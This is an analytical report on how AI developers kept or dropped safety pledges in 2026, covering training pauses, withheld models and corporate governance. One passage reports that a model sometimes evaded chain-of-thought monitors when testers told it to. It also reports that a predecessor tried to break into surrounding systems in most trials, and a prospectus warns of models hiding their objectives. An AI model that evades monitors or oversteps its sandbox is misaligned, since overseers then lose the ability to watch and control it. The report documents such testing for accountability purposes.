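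Competition was one reason for the rewrite, by Anthropic's own account. Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Competition meant that Anthropic risked falling behind if it kept the pledge. Ambiguous tests and slow governments were also real problems, but they only made the pledge harder to apply or less useful to others.

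### Former allies turn on the company

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post that Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under such strong competition, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the dangers kept going because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

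Jacob Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The timing makes it hard to doubt his sincerity, though it doesn't show that he is right about the risk.

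Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The admission is notable because he had defended the pause pledge in 2023, and a pause is most useful to a company that has not yet solved alignment.

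On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed, so the signatories can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down.

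The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" doesn't fairly describe the 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic announced in a long post and explained to TIME. It better fits the March 2025 change. In its online log, Anthropic described that version as containing "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. Readers had to look in the policy's own list of changes to find the old promise.

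In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Anthropic can cite the frameworks that its rivals adopted after 2023, but these don't answer the complaint about the pledge, because Anthropic later set its rivals an example by withdrawing it.

### Dropped, but not broken

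There is no clear evidence that Anthropic broke its promise, although some critics say it did. By the definitions used here, breaking it would have meant training or releasing a model without the required safeguards while the old policy was still in force. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.6 was close and subjective, however. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new version before declaring that it had met the research threshold.

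"Dropped" is a fairer description of the pause pledge than "openly narrowed", though "openly narrowed" fits the policy as a whole, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and added the Risk Reports. It also fits the pledge's wording, since Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. But neither situation seems to describe late 2026, when OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's and outsiders had little evidence that every leading developer had contained the risk. The remaining promises would therefore probably not delay anything in Anthropic's current market.

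People who relied on what employees told them have a stronger complaint. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account for the promise. Thomas accepted much of this. He wrote that the original policy and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new policy reflects, and that he was among those who had shown poor judgement. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

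## Training runs and releases that were held back in 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. OpenAI still had a similar rule in its safety framework, however, and had to apply it six months later. Anthropic and Google also kept strong models from most customers that year.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind has two capability thresholds. These are the ones for cybersecurity.

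| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing limits on large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Have safeguards during development too, and "halt further development" until it has specified what the Critical standard requires |

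OpenAI loses sales while it holds back a model rated High until the safeguards are ready. A Critical rating can also halt research, which makes the rule much harder to keep.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet defined the Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and top management decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the text barely mentions how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair to the release rules, which leave almost everything to OpenAI's judgement, but less fair to the instruction to halt development, which is fairly clear.

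The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

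The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits how far a developer can lower its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could go down to 61%, but the rival couldn't then use the same clause to go below 60%. Even so, every other developer could weaken its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its decisions about Astra in August and September 2026. Its closest rival, Anthropic, had recently added safeguards to its own best hacking model before releasing it, so OpenAI had little excuse to invoke the clause. We therefore don't know how OpenAI would behave if a careless competitor were about to overtake it.

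### Two decisions in August

OpenAI made two separate decisions to slow down, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explained together on 18 August. OpenAI first stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of the July security incident at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Then, on 6 August, it concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

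The slowdown had begun before the Astra finding. Earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some training of Astra |
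| 7 August | Paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and was still holding back some smaller experiments |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs under stricter controls and tests of Astra that met the new rules. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. The pause was still the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns.

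OpenAI restarted the paused work job by job, starting with safety research. Programs written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, with less access to the internet. Automated monitors had to cover every training run and test in which a model used tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If a monitor raised the most serious kind of alarm, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

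The monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that this worked less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But in a test based on the July incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of trials, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This result is only moderately reassuring, and OpenAI later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

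### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On a strict reading of its framework, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had defined the Critical standard. Instead, it halted only the work that fell short of security rules it was still writing. It also had not updated the framework first, and on 18 August it was still promising to.

OpenAI could argue that the new security rules were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. This is a reasonable interpretation, and the 2025 text said only that the company expected to make an update. "Kept" is the best description, because OpenAI slowed its most important product and strengthened its safeguards before releasing it. But a company that writes the standard after its model may have crossed the threshold can choose one it can meet quickly.

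The framework still had some effect even though OpenAI had reportedly split up its Preparedness team the month before, a claim the company disputes. A month later OpenAI held back another product. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 would probably be late.

### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Astra came out 27 days after the company's warning, so the Critical finding can't have delayed it by more than that. The earlier pause may have added as much as two weeks. Such a delay is long by OpenAI's recent standards, since its next models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out 19 days after Astra.

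OpenAI could probably afford the lost sales. In August its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to The Next Web. If we assume, purely for illustration, that Astra raised that by 10%, a 27-day delay cost about $300 million, or less than 1% of a year's revenue.

Monitoring may reduce the models' work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. With a fixed number of chips, those models can do about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2). Over a year, that is the same as stopping them for about two months.

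OpenAI did not visibly fall behind. Patience (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Astra led most of OpenAI's own comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The training run that OpenAI held back longest was for later versions, so any setback from the delay would not have shown in September. But in November OpenAI's best model was still roughly level with Anthropic's.

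OpenAI also restricted what customers could do with Astra. Fried reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying customers following "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers, because attackers could use them as easily as defenders. This restriction also blocks some legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may mistakenly stop ordinary tasks, including long ones that have nothing to do with security. Customers notice these interruptions, so OpenAI will face pressure to loosen the safeguards long after people have forgotten the delay.

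The racing models predict that a developer with close rivals will cut its most expensive precautions, and OpenAI did the opposite. But it had selfish reasons to be careful. Another break-in by its own models could have led to lawsuits and spoiled its planned share sale, and California law now requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is good evidence that a commitment can hold when breaking it would also be bad for business, but much weaker evidence that one would hold when the precaution protects only outsiders.

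### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had waited for stronger safeguards against hacking (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among those that received a preview through the Project Glasswing programme. The partners could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. When Anthropic released a safer version in June, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

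Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking abilities, though the company's policy did not require this. From late February, Anthropic promised to delay a model only in certain situations involving automated AI research.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and the dates support him. Anthropic kept Mythos off the open market for four months, about twice the two months between its release of Claude Opus 4.6 and its announcement of the Mythos preview. In October the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If GLM's developer caught up at about that time, Anthropic had roughly eight months before a Chinese rival came close, and it held Mythos back for half of them.

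There are reasons to discount the sacrifice. Amodei was defending the company against a critic and did not say how much revenue it had lost. Anthropic's researchers could also use the model to speed up their experiments, so the company gave up sales but could still use the model to develop its successor.

A shortage of chips may have contributed to the delay in releasing Mythos. Some observers suspected that the model was too large to run economically on the hardware Anthropic had that spring. If the company's chips were already in use serving smaller models to customers, an earlier release would have brought in little extra money. The shortage would not explain why Anthropic added new hacking safeguards before the release.

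Fear of copying is a less convincing explanation for the limited release. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers, and limiting the number of users makes those answers harder to collect. But Anthropic gave the preview to Google and Microsoft, which both build competing models.

The Mythos delay fits the racing models, since Anthropic had a lead of several months. It is therefore evidence that Anthropic would use a comfortable lead to be careful, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept falling behind.

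### The government's order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days later. Because Anthropic had no choice, the withdrawal isn't evidence of whether it would hold back a model voluntarily.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify as voluntary or forced. The company initially limited the release at the government's request. It could in theory have refused, but it may not have felt free to, because the government had just pulled a rival's products from the market. A June executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models, and the Lawfare analysis argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

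The same threat makes OpenAI's August delay look slightly less voluntary, because it gave OpenAI good reason to fix Astra's safeguards before officials demanded it. But a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, and nobody has reported an order. Anthropic began withholding Mythos months before the June order, so Mythos is better evidence of voluntary restraint.

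### Google's restricted model

Google limited access to its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users in the autumn. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Carbon took first place on its index on 28 October, nine points above Google's previous model.

Google's decision to keep Carbon, the top-ranked model, from most customers is weak evidence about safety commitments unless Google can point to a safeguard it was waiting for. A small release can also help a company that is short of chips or still fixing faults, and the restriction alone doesn't show which reason mattered. Google also had other products to sell, which made the restriction less of a sacrifice. Three weeks later it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

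### Delaying a model before training it

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, moved from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

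Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Unlike the wait to release Mythos, this delay also postpones whatever the new model would have contributed to research. But Anthropic, which was already short of computing power in the third quarter, can use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments. The delay was still under way when Amodei announced it, so it is too early to say that Anthropic kept its promise.

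Caution has some commercial benefits for Anthropic. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates tell them this. A reputation for holding back may therefore attract researchers whom Anthropic could not win with money alone. This lowers the net cost of the delay, though it doesn't make the delay insincere.

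Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei described this as an experiment. The wait probably slows research very little for now, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 20% faster, an invented figure, a two-week wait loses less than three days of progress. A much stronger model would speed up their work more, so keeping it from them for two weeks would lose far more progress.

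## Charters, trusts and shareholders

OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders could have cancelled the delays of 2026 at any time. Both companies had also tried a structure, meant to last longer, in which people with no financial stake could overrule investors and even the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to use that power in 2023 and lost within days. Anthropic's structure has operated with public shareholders only since November 2026.

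### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race at the last stage, when a developer is most tempted to skip precautions. In the 2013 racing model, the leader cuts its safety level because the follower might overtake it by taking fewer precautions, so a follower that joins the leader removes the reason for the cut.

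By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing than donors would give. It set up a company that could take investment, and put the non-profit's board in charge of it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and everything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps of everyone with a stake added up to $1 trillion. The non-profit would get nothing if the company paid out $800 billion in total, but $4 trillion if it paid out $5 trillion. The cap also gave investors less reason to favour a risky launch, since anyone who had reached it would gain nothing from further profit.

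Investors could not vote on who sat on the non-profit's board, and most of its directors could not hold a stake in the company. On paper, the directors could dismiss the chief executive however much it cost the shareholders.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told the public and the staff very little else.

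Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. By Monday it had offered Altman and Greg Brockman jobs running a new research group and assured OpenAI's employees that they could follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed.

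OpenAI's employees stood to make a lot of money from a share sale the company was arranging, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. It valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman came back four days after the dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and the share sale went ahead.

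Money wasn't the only possible motive for signing. Many employees liked Altman, the board had not explained itself, and OpenAI might have collapsed without its leaders. Nobody can say how many people would have signed if they had owned no shares. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. The episode therefore tested whether the directors could use their most important power, removing the chief executive, rather than whether they could block a dangerous product.

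Helen Toner, one of the four, reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work at a company with no charter or profit cap. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't stop everyone else from leaving with him. Hobart (2026) argues in *Understanding Anthropic* that even an owner with nearly all the shares is in charge only in a legal sense, because it is hard to make people do things they don't want to do.

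### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. It removed the profit cap and gave investors and employees ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rose enough.

In the example above, and ignoring that extra right, a 26% stake would give the foundation $208 billion of an $800 billion payout, compared with nothing under the cap. Of a $5 trillion payout, it would get $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The foundation does better under the new arrangement if the company pays out less than about $1.35 trillion and worse above that, so it gave up the most in the case the cap was written for, in which AGI makes its developer extremely rich.

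The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the restructuring in court. They agreed not to object in return for several conditions, which OpenAI accepted. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. That is a much stronger check than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the final decision to Altman or someone he designates.

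It is harder to say whether the committee would use this power. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mostly have handed out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thought it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are partial exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI and later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. OpenAI has not said whether the committee had anything to do with the slowdown that August.

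The conditions could also change. A commentator interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. This is speculation, but OpenAI has already replaced one structure that made it harder to raise money.

### The AGI clause and the charter promise

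OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained another protection. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, and the non-profit's board decided when AGI had arrived. In principle, the board could have kept the most powerful systems from OpenAI's largest investor by declaring that it had.

The companies removed this power in two steps, and Willison (2026) collects the wording of both. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder.

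There was a good argument for removing the clause, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Fixed dates avoid that dispute, but they also prevent a safety-minded board from using the arrival of AGI to cut off a commercial partner.

OpenAI has not formally ended the charter's promise to help a rival. But it has never announced that another developer qualified, and in late 2026 it was competing with Anthropic as hard as ever. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and the conditions it accepted in 2025 give outsiders no part in that decision. To keep the promise, it would have to tell its investors that a competitor was safe and likely to build AGI first.

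Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it has a published safety framework and its best model is roughly level with OpenAI's. But if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, nobody else can get close to it first, and the promise has lapsed without ever applying. If he is wrong, OpenAI has neither kept nor broken the promise, and probably never will, because the wording is loose and only OpenAI can decide that the condition has been met.

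### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, chose a different arrangement. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run, and it must also consider the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the October prospectus, describes the company's structure as "novel", which is fair given its five classes of share.

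| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
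| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of this structure meant to protect the mission. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic explains that the trust's power to appoint directors originally grew in stages, as time passed and the company raised money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. The founders choose the other three through the general vote.

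The trust's right to appoint a majority of directors does not guarantee that its appointees hold a majority. LessWrong writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If they had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote. There is no sign that such a split occurred, but by leaving the seat empty, the trust gave up its main advantage for months.

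*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and under Anthropic's safety policy they must approve some of its risk reports. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether a dangerous model is released.

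Much therefore depends on the trustees. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who held office in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to notice bad management or a national security problem, but none has made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

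### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts differ on who can overrule the trust, partly because the rules changed during 2026 and Anthropic kept some of them private. In June, Fortune summarised a legal paper which found that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which let the trust's special share become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

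After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the flotation moved this power away from outside investors, which should protect the mission from people who bought shares only to make money. But it also means the trust can't reliably stop the founders from doing something most of the staff support.

In September, before the prospectus came out, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' Class E shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The shares give Anthropic's employees a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees lacked when they defeated their board in 2023, so a similar conflict at Anthropic could at least follow agreed rules.

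But employees who vote on the mission also tend to own ordinary shares. A hypothetical engineer with 20,000 shares would hold $1.66 million at the flotation price of $83, and would lose $830,000 if the trust pushed for a long pause that halved the price. Some staff would accept that. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his options vested, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. However, the petition's signers had less to lose than they would from a pause by one company, because a slowdown that applies to everyone doesn't hand customers to a rival. It is unknown whether most employees would back the trust in an expensive dispute, and OpenAI's experience is discouraging.

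### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The prospectus's clearest example of a restriction that costs Anthropic business comes from its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

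Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. It kept the restriction despite these risks. This is good evidence that the company will give up some revenue for a principle, though the loss was hard to see while sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

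Anthropic also presented safety as part of its appeal. It said on the cover of its prospectus that its legal form was "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", and companies seldom put anything there that they expect to deter buyers. A reputation for care may well help to win cautious customers, such as banks, but it probably doesn't explain most of the growth. Hobart attributes Anthropic's success largely to software engineers and its programming tool, Claude Code, whose heaviest business users spend about 20 times as much a month as business customers who don't use it. People who choose a model because it writes good code may leave if a safety rule makes its code worse.

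Anthropic warned investors in unusually frank terms that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models' growing ability to hide their objectives might make it harder to measure how well they are aligned. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. These warnings also serve Anthropic's interests, because shareholders who have read them will find it harder to claim later that the company hid the danger. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

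### Whether founder control protects the mission

Anthropic began trading on 19 November, and its founders' special share took effect with the sale. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Defenders of founder control argue that shareholders who watch quarterly results will object to anything that costs money now and brings returns years later, or that mainly benefits other people. Safety work often fits both descriptions. Investors in an ordinary company who were unhappy with a third-quarter loss could elect directors who promised to cancel expensive delays, but Anthropic's outside shareholders can't, even if they all vote the same way.

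Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay eleven days after trading began, which is the kind of decision the defenders have in mind. The founders' finances may also help. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the flotation price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Each would still have about $4 billion, so the pledge weakens but doesn't remove their interest in the share price.

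Founder control hasn't put investors off. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies going public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Shares in technology companies with more than one class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may mostly reflect bargaining power, since founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes and still find buyers. The returns also don't measure how careful a company was.

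The defenders are right about quarterly pressure, but Anthropic's history suggests it wasn't the main threat. The company dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders, and its leaders blamed competitors. A special share doesn't reduce competition or the computing bills the company must pay whoever controls the board. Founder control lets the founders act on their own judgement, even if they decide the company has to keep up with its competitors.

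Suppliers also have influence without votes. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the flotation. Several have separate contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that this doesn't show any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. The share sales also brought Anthropic about $117 billion after costs, so it depends less on any one supplier for now.

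The founders' protection also has gaps. If most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. Outside pressure would be strongest in disputes that divide the founders, such as whether to give up a profitable model. The special share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, so the choice of trustees could eventually matter much more than it does now.

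### Who can go to court

OpenAI's mission has outside protection because the attorneys general who negotiated the 2025 conditions can act if the company ignores those conditions. Although they have many other duties and depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them, they don't own shares in the company.

Shareholders are the main enforcers of Anthropic's duty to balance profit with its public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of its shares to sue over that duty. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, so they would have needed a stake worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. The flotation therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, which its critics tend to overlook.

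A shareholder lawsuit would still be difficult to win. The law generally protects directors who made an informed decision with no personal conflict, unless no sensible person could have approved it. Directors can therefore badly misjudge the balance between safety and profit without breaking the law. Shareholders may also be more inclined to sue because a company earned too little than because it took too many risks with other people's safety. People who own no shares can't sue over this duty, even if the company's models have harmed them.

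## Pledge-keeping across the industry and the laws that enforce it

People who own no shares in a developer can check whether it keeps its promises, and some state officials can now take it to court if it doesn't. Researchers have scored many companies at once, mostly from published documents. These studies are less detailed than the single-company cases, but they have the advantage that nobody chose the companies because something had gone wrong there.

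### Sixteen companies and the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

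The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

A company can score low without having broken a promise. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in public. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so some companies may have had nothing to report.

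High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that made neither got the points automatically. Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, because its documents described safety assessments before launch. But in March 2023 the manager of Google's reviewers had removed their recommendation to block Bard. OpenAI earned the highest total for a period in which its Superalignment team was not getting the chips it asked for. The scores therefore measure how many promises a company can document rather than how many it kept.

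### Frameworks promised in Seoul

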